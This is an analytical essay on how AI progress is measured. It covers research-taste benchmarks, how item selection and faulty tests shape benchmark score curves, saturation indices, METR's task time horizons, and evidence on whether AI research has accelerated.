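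The evidence so far also suggests that machines do not improve along the human dimension. If they did, GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.5 should have been about the same number of SDs on every exam, apart from noise and ceilings, but it was almost four times as large in calculus as on the SAT. Models also seem to be better at some parts of research taste than others. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between pairs of AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other humans and 50% for guessing. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models write research proposals from the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell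 far behind on concrete approaches. Yet a slightly later version of Fable was about level with leading experts at designing experiments, in a test described below. The two benchmarks may understate the models' judgement, since the researchers they are compared with can be wrong, but one number of SDs still could not describe all three results.

Human data cannot test whether returns stay constant beyond the best human. Greenblatt defended the assumption by arguing that returns at the top of the human range look heavy-tailed. The best research scientist at an AI company seems to be much better than the median one at turning computation into progress, so it would be odd if the benefits of ability stopped exactly at the top of the human range. This is a good reason to expect some further gains just above that range, but much weaker support for a particular factor at 9 or 11 SDs. Greenblatt himself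 thought it plausible that diminishing returns would "bite hard only a bit beyond the human range". The best researchers may also get the best projects and the most computation, which would make ability look more valuable than it is.

The forecasters also argue that a rough guide is better than none. The AI Futures Project says that many of its model's numbers are guesses and does not ask anyone to trust the model completely, but writing the guesses down lets other people see which ones matter. Some conclusions also do not depend on the extrapolation. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) used deliberately conservative assumptions and still suggested that existing trends would lead to extremely powerful AI, even without superhuman research taste. The extrapolation mainly affects how quickly things would move after that.

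METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI assistance alone accounted for a speed-up of 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their AI Futures Model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They now expect AI to be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027, but they could not establish which part of the model had failed. The figure for overall speed is consistent with taste rising faster per tenfold increase, each SD being worth more, or coding assistance mattering more than they thought.

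### Measuring taste in hours of computation

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures part of research taste without using SDs. Jaffe and Sherburn gave AI models eight unfamiliar research problems, such as curating training data or fine-tuning a model. The model being tested designed experiments and interpreted their results, while the same separate AI wrote and ran the code in every attempt. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt at each problem became the standard.

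The main result is the model's compute multiplier, which is the computing time the expert needs to reach a certain score divided by the time the model needs. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and Fable 5.1 had 1.68, with an interval that included 1.

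A ratio of computing hours means the same thing wherever it occurs, but converting Opus 5.5's lead into SDs would require a factor per SD. The same saving in hours would be a lead of 1.9 SDs with the AI Futures Model's factor of 1.55, and 4.6 SDs with a factor of 1.2. Computing time is also one of the inputs that define the difficulty of progress, so a model of research speed can use such a ratio directly, without a survey about what an SD of taste is worth.

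The unit can also be used after machines surpass people. Comparing a model with an expert doesn't measure how far the model exceeds the expert's final score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compared recent models with an earlier one, Opus 5.0, and then converted the result into human units. Researchers could compare later models with their predecessors in the same way to see whether each increase in effective compute continues to save the same proportion of experimental time. Human SDs cannot measure these returns beyond the human range.

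The choice between hours and scores still affects how fast progress appears to be. The best models' multiplier in computing time doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since. Their final score, on a scale where a naive attempt gets 0 and the expert gets 1, doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant acceleration.

Both trends come from the same experiments. Suppose an expert scores 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40, gaining 0.1 with each doubling of time, and a model follows the same curve twice as fast. The model reaches 1.0 after 20 hours, so its compute multiplier is 2, but its final score after 40 hours is only 1.1. When extra hours add little to the score, a small rise in the score corresponds to many extra hours. Hours are the better measure for forecasting the speed of research, since a company would save computing time. Anyone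 who wants to know how good the resulting AI will be has more reason to look at the scores.

The eight problems are not representative, even when progress is measured in natural units, because they run on one chip, give quick and reliable feedback, and leave out the choice of which problem to work on. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems and found that the multipliers of two models fell to 49% and 40% of their usual values, though with so few problems neither fall was statistically significant. Because the two models lost similar proportions, the trial provided no evidence that the growth rate would differ on messier work.

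The models also reached their scores differently from the experts. The strongest humans measured how much results varied from run to run and ignored improvements smaller than that variation, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 final submissions by models and found no genuinely new component in any of them, but they found none in the humans' submissions either. Models may have done well so far by tuning and combining known methods, in which case the trend could slow when those run out. It could also speed up, because an average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 against $9,123 for an expert, which leaves room to spend much more on each model attempt.

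Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into the AI Futures Model, using the August 2026 settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its builders. The share of simulations with a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. These figures are based on the assumptions that the recent trend continues and that AI improves as quickly at choosing problems as at designing experiments. TasteVal has no data on how well AI chooses problems, and its recent trend covers less than a year.

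## Score curves of single benchmarks

Few benchmarks have a unit as clear as TasteVal's hours of computation. Most consist of a fixed list of questions or tasks, called items, and the score is the percentage a model gets right. If we plot the best score at each date, the curve often starts near zero, climbs steeply and levels off below 100%. This shape depends partly on which items the benchmark's designers chose, which people commonly overlook when they take the levelling off as a sign that AI progress has hit a wall, or the steep part as a sign that progress is easy.

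### Item difficulties and the shape of a curve

Suppose each item has a difficulty on the same scale as capability, and a system solves the item once its capability passes that level. Let F(x) be the share of items with a difficulty of x or less, and let C(t) be the capability of the best system at date t. The best score at that date is then

s(t) = F(C(t)).

We cannot infer C(t) from the score curve alone, because for any rising score curve and any rising path of capability, some distribution of item difficulties F fits both. We construct F by setting F(C(t)) equal to the observed score s(t) at each date t. Capability passes each level only once, so F has only one value at each level. F also never falls and stays between 0 and 1, so it is a valid distribution of difficulties.

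The table applies this to a benchmark with 100 items. We assume that equal gaps on the capability scale are equal in some meaningful sense, so that the three paths really differ.

| Year | Items solved | Capability, steady | Capability, accelerating | Capability, slowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 15 | 20 | 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 40 | 30 | 16 | 58 |
| 3 | 70 | 40 | 24 | 66 |
| 4 | 90 | 50 | 40 | 70 |
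| 5 | 97 | 60 | 72 | 72 |

On the steady path, 10 items have difficulties between 10 and 20, 25 have difficulties between 20 and 30, and so on. On the accelerating path, the same 10 items lie between 10 and 12, and the next 25 between 12 and 16. Both paths produce the same scores every year, and the systems solve the items in the same order, so no one could tell which path was real even from a full record of right and wrong answers.

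In the fifth year the score rises by only 7 points, which looks as if progress has nearly stopped, but on the accelerating path capability gains 32 points that year, more than in the previous four years combined. The score rises fastest in the third year, by 30 points, but on the slowing path capability gains only 8 points that year, a quarter of its first-year gain.

The slope of the curve shows what gets mixed together. In the small model from the first section, capability grows at the rate R/d(C), where R is inputs and d is the difficulty per point. If f(C) is the number of items per point of capability at level C, the score grows at the rate

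f(C) × R/d(C).

A steep curve may mean that progress is easy (a low d), that spending is high (a high R), or that the test has many items near the current level (a high f). Putting many benchmarks on one scale, as the Epoch index does, helps locate the items, but someone must first choose how capability relates to score.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

An early argument about steep curves concerned the size of language models. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", such as reasoning in several steps, which small models lacked and which seemed to appear suddenly once models passed a certain size or amount of training computation. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps might be a mirage caused by the choice of metric.

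Arithmetic with long answers shows how a metric can make smooth improvement look sudden. Suppose a model must write a ten-digit number, gets each digit right with probability p, and scores only if all ten are right. If its chances on the digits are independent, it succeeds with probability p¹⁰. As p rises smoothly from 60% to 70%, 80%, 90% and 99%, the score rises from 0.6% to 3%, 11%, 35% and 90%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simpler case, in which a hidden score rises with the logarithm of the model's scale and the benchmark records only whether that score has passed a threshold. The recorded result then jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point.

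Other researchers found jumps that persisted when the metric changed. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested models at intermediate points in training on two broad knowledge tests, MMLU and C-Eval. They measured accuracy, the probability assigned to the correct answer, and the Brier score, which measures the error in all the predicted probabilities. On all three measures, performance improved markedly only after the model's pre-training loss, its error in predicting text, fell below a threshold.

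*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models to add numbers, then tested them on longer numbers. Models that differed only in their random training seed fell into two clusters, even on a continuous measure (the largest error on any single token of the answer). If researchers train only one model of each size, a switch from the worse cluster to the better one could look like an effect of size.

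A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), rejected the claim that the jumps disappear under better metrics, citing jumps that remained in modular arithmetic and French–English translation. It also criticised the statistical test for a jump, under which four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not have counted as showing emergence. Lu and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), attributed many supposed emergent abilities to memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt.

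*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook account, still presents both the original claim and the reply. Some jumps probably came from the metric and others from the models. This distinction matters little for the difficulty of progress. A smooth curve in the probability of a correct answer can become a sharp curve in accuracy without any change in the cost of training the models, and a real jump at one threshold is no evidence about how much computation the next one will take.

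### How questions get into a benchmark

Benchmark-makers often keep questions because current models fail them. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, is the clearest example. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe how nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics, competed for shares of a $500,000 prize pool. Contributors had to try each question on several leading models before submitting it. A question with an exact answer went forward only if the models could not solve it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse on average than random guessing. When a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to change the question, for example by adding answer choices. Human experts then reviewed the about 13,000 questions that remained after more than 70,000 attempts.

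When the finished exam came out in early 2025, OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% and GPT-4o scored 2.7%. Phan and colleagues wrote that such low scores were "partially by design". They attributed the few right answers to noise, since a model can fail a question once and guess it correctly the next time, and warned that small changes near zero were not strong evidence of progress.

This kind of filtering can even produce a jump without any progress. Suppose two equally good models each solve 60 of 100 candidate questions, 48 of them solved by both. A benchmark-maker keeps only the 40 questions that the first model fails. The first model now scores 0%, and the second, which solves 12 of the 40, scores 30%. If the second model came out a year later, the score curve would rise 30 points even though the models are equally good. Phan and colleagues filtered against several models, which should make this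 effect smaller, but a later model with different weaknesses would still have had an advantage.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose quickly. Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that models would exceed 50% by the end of 2025. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think held the record on 12 February 2026, at 48.4%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

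Most of this rise must be real, because a filter cannot explain how a model could answer three-quarters of such hard questions. But the first and last scores are not directly comparable, because the 2025 models received a standard prompt asking for their reasoning and an answer, while Fable 5.2 could use tools. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search, code execution and other aids, according to a summary of Anthropic's results also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. If tools helped Fable 5.2 about as much, they account for around 8 of the 66 points.

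Refusals can also affect a model's score. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in one test and scored 53%. If the refusals counted as wrong answers, it was right on 58% of the questions it attempted.

The exam's filter removed most of the questions that models could already answer, and contributors had to supply questions that an expert could still answer and a reviewer could check. If many of the remaining questions were only slightly beyond the models of the time, a modest gain in capability would have been enough to solve many of them. The steep rise in scores therefore also does not show that the questions were close together in difficulty for people, or that the research behind the rise took few resources.

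A different filter can make scores start near the top. Google researchers built *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) from questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They tried each initial question four times on each of five models and kept it if any model failed once. A question that every model gets right 97% of the time has a 46% chance of at least one failure in 20 independent attempts, so this filter lets through many questions that models nearly always get right. When the benchmark came out in November 2026, the five best models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try.

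Both benchmarks contain questions that models had failed, but the best scores began at about 8% on one and 98% on the other. This difference is partly due to how the questions were filtered, so neither starting score is a good measure of how far AI had to go.

### The ceiling of a curve

Forecasters often fit a benchmark's scores with a logistic curve, which has the form

s(t) = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − m))).

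K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate and m is the date at which the score reaches half the ceiling. Long before that date, the 1 in the denominator is tiny compared with the other term, and the formula is close to

s(t) ≈ K e^(−rm) × e^(rt).

The ceiling now appears only in the product K e^(−rm). A curve with twice the ceiling and a correspondingly later midpoint has the same product, so the early scores look the same. The table shows two curves that both start at about 1% and at first nearly double every year.

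| Year | Score with a ceiling of 50% | Score with a ceiling of 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 6.9% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 12.1% | 13.8% |
| 6 | 28.1% | 39.0% |
| 8 | 41.8% | 71.9% |
| 10 | 47.7% | 91.1% |

After three years the curves are half a point apart. On a 100-item test, a score of 7% has a standard error of about 2.6 points from chance alone, so nobody could tell which curve was right. If scores were exact and the curve were known to be logistic, scores from three dates would be enough to calculate the ceiling, K. But real scores are noisy, and a forecaster usually has little reason to assume a logistic curve rather than another S-curve that bends earlier or later. Without an assumption about the shape, even exact early scores would not determine the ceiling.

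An estimate of K would also measure a property of the test rather than of AI. A percentage score cannot exceed 100%, and systems would approach that limit however fast their capability was growing. If K is below 100%, the cause may be the models or the test.

### Plateaus from faulty tests

Scores on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software faults, plateaued partly because of the test itself. Engineers had already screened its 500 tasks for problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) noted that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, after much faster earlier progress, and asked whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the dataset.

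OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected working solutions for not matching details that the task description never stated. One test tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description did not mention, so it would reject any fix that used a different name. Other tests checked for features that the description had not requested. In one case, the original software change had fixed three bugs, and the tests checked all three, but the description covered only one.

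If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible and all the others were sound, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. In the six months that looked like a slowdown, the best models would then have gone from 8.7 points below that ceiling to 2.7 points below it, eliminating more than two-thirds of the failures on sound tasks.

But that is a best case. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible, and that the models it checked had been trained on some of the problems or solutions. A model that scored 80.9% would have solved about 97% of the 418 other tasks if it had solved none of the 82 faulty ones, but about 89% if it had solved 31 of them. The audit also covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it would have missed any overly lenient tests on tasks that o3 reliably passed. The plateau is therefore weak evidence of a wall, and the faults do not show how fast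 coding ability was growing.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark as well. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests were too strict, while others let incomplete solutions pass.

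If 30% of the tasks were broken, the sound ones could contribute at most 70 points, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Faulty tests can raise scores as well as limit them, so the steep rise on SWE-Bench Pro calls for as much caution as the plateau on SWE-bench Verified.

The procedure for running a benchmark can also change. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch runs 484 of the 500 tasks and in February 2026 made a major upgrade to its scaffold, the software that lets a model read files and run commands. Comparing scores from before and after the upgrade therefore measures the change in scaffold as well as the difference between models.

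### Saturation and stagnation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), the most systematic study of flattening curves, examines how close together the best models' scores are at a single time. It analyses 60 text-based benchmarks for language models. A benchmark counts as saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to its ceiling. If the top models are indistinguishable but not close to the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated, and a new kind of model may separate the scores again.

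To measure saturation, they take the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅ and compare the gap with the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of items. The uncertainty is

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/√n],

where n is the number of items. The saturation index is

S = exp(−R²), with R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE.

The index is 1 if the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues divided by √n, rather than by n as in an ordinary standard error, so that a few very large benchmarks would not dominate the results.

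| Best and fifth-best scores | Items | Saturation index |
|---|---|---|
| 92% and 90% | 400 | 0.95 |
| 92% and 90% | 10,000 | 0.78 |
| 12% and 10% | 10,000 | 0.82 |

These invented cases show two weaknesses of the index. First, it is slightly higher for models stuck near 10% than for models near 90% on a test of the same size, because the formula has no independent measure of the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, and acknowledge that a high index at a low score means stagnation. Second, the index depends heavily on the square root. With the ordinary standard error, the index in the second row would be practically zero.

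Akhtar and colleagues found that 29 of the 60 benchmarks had a saturation index of at least 0.7, which they class as high or very high, and 14 of these had an index of at least 0.9. When they tried other settings, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18% to 48% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories, depending on the change. The claim that some benchmarks are more saturated than others is therefore better supported than the figure of 29.

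Age and test size had the most consistent links with saturation. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, though the trend across age groups was not statistically significant. Larger tests had lower saturation, partly because the formula gives them lower values, as the first two rows of the table show, and partly because a test with more items can detect smaller differences between models.

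Akhtar and colleagues concluded that keeping test questions private does not appear to prevent saturation, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks they studied were private. If two of those four had been saturated, the 95% interval for the true saturation rate among private benchmarks would have run from about 7% to 93%. The data are therefore compatible with a large benefit from privacy or with none. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to take longer to saturate than others of similar age. Using open-ended answers instead of multiple choice made no visible difference.

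Akhtar and colleagues suggest that older benchmarks are more saturated because developers have had longer to optimise for them. The correlation fits that explanation, but it would also appear if no developer had ever looked at the tests. People wrote older benchmarks for weaker models, so as models improved in general, they would solve the hardest items on older tests before those on newer tests. Faults in old benchmarks might also explain the correlation. The 40 benchmarks with documented problems were more saturated than the rest, but they were also older, with an average age of 51.5 months compared with 30.9.

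Choosing among these explanations requires a different kind of data, such as scores on new questions written to match an old test. If models did much worse on the new questions, optimisation for the old ones would be the more likely cause. Even if we knew why a test had saturated, we would not know how difficult the next improvement in AI would be, because the top models can score about the same on a test whether their capability is growing quickly, slowly or not at all.

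### Dates and reliability

A score can still answer some practical questions, such as what models could do by a given date. By 9 November 2026, a model using tools could answer about 74% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam. The exam has 2,500 questions, so the 95% margin of error from the choice of questions is less than 2 points either way. This became possible on that date or earlier. Developers test models before releasing them and may already have had a better one, so a curve of public scores tends to lag behind what models can do.

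The result applies to the stated task. Phan and colleagues wrote that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed-ended academic questions, but would not alone suggest that a model could do research by itself. A model that scores 74% might answer 74% of the questions reliably and always fail the others, or it might have a 74% chance of answering each question correctly. Someone who wants to use the model needs to know which is true, and can find out by testing it repeatedly on the same questions.

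Humanity's First Exam measures this directly. Its 544 questions come in families of four close variants, and Kelly and colleagues checked whether models succeeded consistently across variants and repeated runs. The five models that scored between 96% and 98% on a single try averaged 85.8% when scored on consistency, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five succeeded on at least one attempt in every family, so they seldom lacked the ability altogether. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

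Small failure rates add up over repeated attempts, so a system with an independent 97% chance of success on each attempt will succeed four times in a row 89% of the time, but sixteen times in a row only 61% of the time. Errors may also be concentrated in particular kinds of task. On Humanity's First Exam, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, and giving models more time to reason helped much less on those questions than on text. An average over the whole exam would therefore be too pessimistic about text tasks and too optimistic about tasks that require reading pictures.

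Showing that a system is reliable takes many trials. If it succeeds in 100 out of 100 independent trials, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, which is more than the number of questions on either exam.

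## Long trends built from many benchmarks

The best models may reach a benchmark's ceiling within only a year or two. To get a longer record, researchers combine many benchmarks into one index, as Epoch AI does, or measure tasks by how long they take people. These series now span several years, and they largely avoid mistaking one test's ceiling for a slowdown in AI. Their slope still depends on inputs divided by difficulty, the R/d of the small model in the first section, and extra years of data don't separate the two. The series are more useful for detecting whether the pace of progress has changed.

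### Trend and break on the Epoch index

Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the models that set a new capability record when they came out. On the scale where WinoGrande is 0, the record rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

They also fitted a line with one break and estimated the date of the break from the data. The break came in April 2024. The slope was 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after it, a speed-up of 1.95 times. This fell just short of the doubling they had set as the threshold for an acceleration.

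Ho and colleagues tested how reliable such a break is by simulating benchmark scores with a known pace of progress. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none, and this share ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. At the 38% rate, even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a reported one could multiply the odds that it was real by at most 1/0.38, or about 2.6. Someone who had put the probability at 20% could raise it to about 40% at most. Ho and colleagues recommend treating a reported acceleration as a reason to look for other evidence.

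### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides some of that evidence. It covers four measures of capability: the Epoch index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index of results on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. In between came separate lines for reasoning models and other models, a line with at most one break, a line whose slope grows with the logarithm of time, a quadratic, a power law and an exponential. (Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, write out intermediate steps before they answer.)

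A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch fitted each curve to the data up to some date and measured its errors on later data. It then added one more observation and repeated both steps. The main test was the average error over the next six months. The conclusions held under four ways of preparing the data, one of which keeps more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

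Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line from 2023 onward. Across these three, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others.

On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best forecasts. Epoch suggested that developers had not trained their models for its conditions, which allow only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. But only about a year of the data comes from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change in the trend. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on the results. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is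 harder to check.

The split between reasoning and other models also relies on hindsight, since someone fitting curves in early 2024 could not have known that later models would fall into these two groups. The result is therefore better evidence of what happened than of how to forecast the next change. Several other accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, and Epoch concluded that it could not "pin down a precise growth rate".

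### Why similar curves give different forecasts

In an invented example, four curves all start at 0, reach 16 after two years and reach 40 after four. One consists of two straight lines, rising by 8 points a year for the first two years and by 12 points a year for the next two. The others are the quadratic 6t + t², the exponential 32(1.5^(t/2) − 1) and the hyperbola 80t/(12 − t), where t is the number of years.

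| Year | Two lines | Quadratic | Exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 3 | 28.0 | 27.0 | 26.8 | 26.7 |
| 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 4.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.7 | 48.0 |
| 6 | 64 | 72 | 76 | 80 |
| 8 | 88 | 112 | 130 | 160 |
| 10 | 112 | 160 | 211 | 400 |

During the first four years, the curves never differ by more than 1.4 points, so a little noise in the scores would hide which one is right. Six months later, they are still within 2 points. By year 10 they differ by 288 points, and in year 12 the hyperbola reaches infinity. A six-month test can reject a badly wrong curve, but it has little power to choose among these four, and the choice hardly matters until the forecast extends much further.

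Whether a curve is called exponential or linear also depends on the scale, since rescaling can turn an exponential into a straight line. A sudden change of pace is firmer evidence than a gradual one, because any smooth change of scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same number and leaves their ratio unchanged. This applies only partly to the actual findings, because the figure of 1.95 compares lines that Ho and colleagues fitted over long periods on each side of the break, and Epoch's reasoning models had jumped to a higher level before their steeper line began.

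### METR's time horizon

METR avoids arbitrary points by measuring capability in hours. A model's time horizon is the length, in human working time, of the tasks it completes half the time. *Measuring* it takes two steps, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes. METR first estimates how long an expert needs for each task, mostly by timing software engineers, and then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

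log(P/(1 − P)) = α − β log₂ t.

P is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t minutes, α reflects the model's ability, and β measures how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. P is 50% when log₂ t = α/β, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. If α/β rises by a fixed amount every year, the horizon grows exponentially.

Time Horizon 1.1, which METR (2026) introduced in January, has 228 tasks, mostly in software. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and estimated the length of the rest. The intervals for recent models are therefore wide, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* shows.

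| Model | Release | Horizon at 50% success (95% interval) | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

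GPT-4's horizon in March 2023 was about 4 minutes. Going from there to 17.4 hours took eight doublings in 37 months, or one every 4.6 months.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) updated the measure with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon of the best models is doubling every 3.6 months. The week-long horizon describes only certain kinds of work, because models did much worse where the work called for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, Newsroom America, 2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring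 philosophical arguments.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. If every recorded time were twice what it should be, every horizon would also be doubled, and the growth rate would stay the same.

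An error in the recorded task times that grows with task length would change the estimated doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had timed stronger engineers on the harder tasks. If a typical engineer's time were proportional to the recorded time raised to the power 1.2, a horizon that appeared to double every 4 months would double every 3.3 months when measured in the typical engineer's time. The mix of tasks also affects the estimate. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

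### Task length and difficulty

An extra hour of human work need not add the same difficulty for AI at every task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* estimates how hard METR's tasks are for AI directly from which models solve them. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises at all. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. Human time can be a poor guide to difficulty on other kinds of task. When METR tried the method on video understanding, it found little correlation between human time and AI success.

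WeirdML also has time horizons, but they are based on estimates rather than on timing people. Its creator asked four language models how long a typical AI researcher would need to reach various scores on 17 tasks. The horizons rose from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.8 months. The four models' estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten, and the creator's own estimates for three of the tasks were 3 to 8 times lower than the models'. Adjusting for this second gap shortened the horizons by a similar factor but lengthened the doubling time only to 5.7 months. As with METR's data, errors in the task times affect the growth rate much less than they affect the horizons themselves.

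The chart leaves out spending, so even perfect measurements of task length and machine difficulty would not show how much it costs to extend the horizon. The horizon also does not directly measure how much AI speeds up research. METR (2026) explains in a note on the method's limitations that measuring that speedup would require data on how long people spend giving AI instructions, waiting for it, checking its work and writing code themselves.

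### A change of pace and its causes

The long trends are good evidence that measured progress in programming and mathematics has sped up since 2023, but much weaker evidence about why. Epoch links the acceleration to reasoning models, but notes that several things changed within a few months. Developers let models use more computation when answering, trained them more heavily by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts), and had them write out their reasoning. The April 2024 break also came several months before the first reasoning models. Its early date may be an artefact of the method, since a continuous line has to bend early to fit a later jump.

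Anthropic's recent progress raises the same problem. METR's estimate that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate relies on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the estimate compares progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025, and that its interval runs from about 1.3 to 3 times. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) found that a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fit the same data quite well.

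If the rate really did double, AI may have increased the labour going into research, or progress may have become easier, as it did when reinforcement learning started to work well (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*). In the small model, these explanations correspond to a rise in R and a fall in d. Davidson adds that the more someone doubts the first explanation, the more they should believe the second, since something must have caused the speed-up.

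METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research. It may be right, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can see the curve but not most of the information about inputs that would help explain it.

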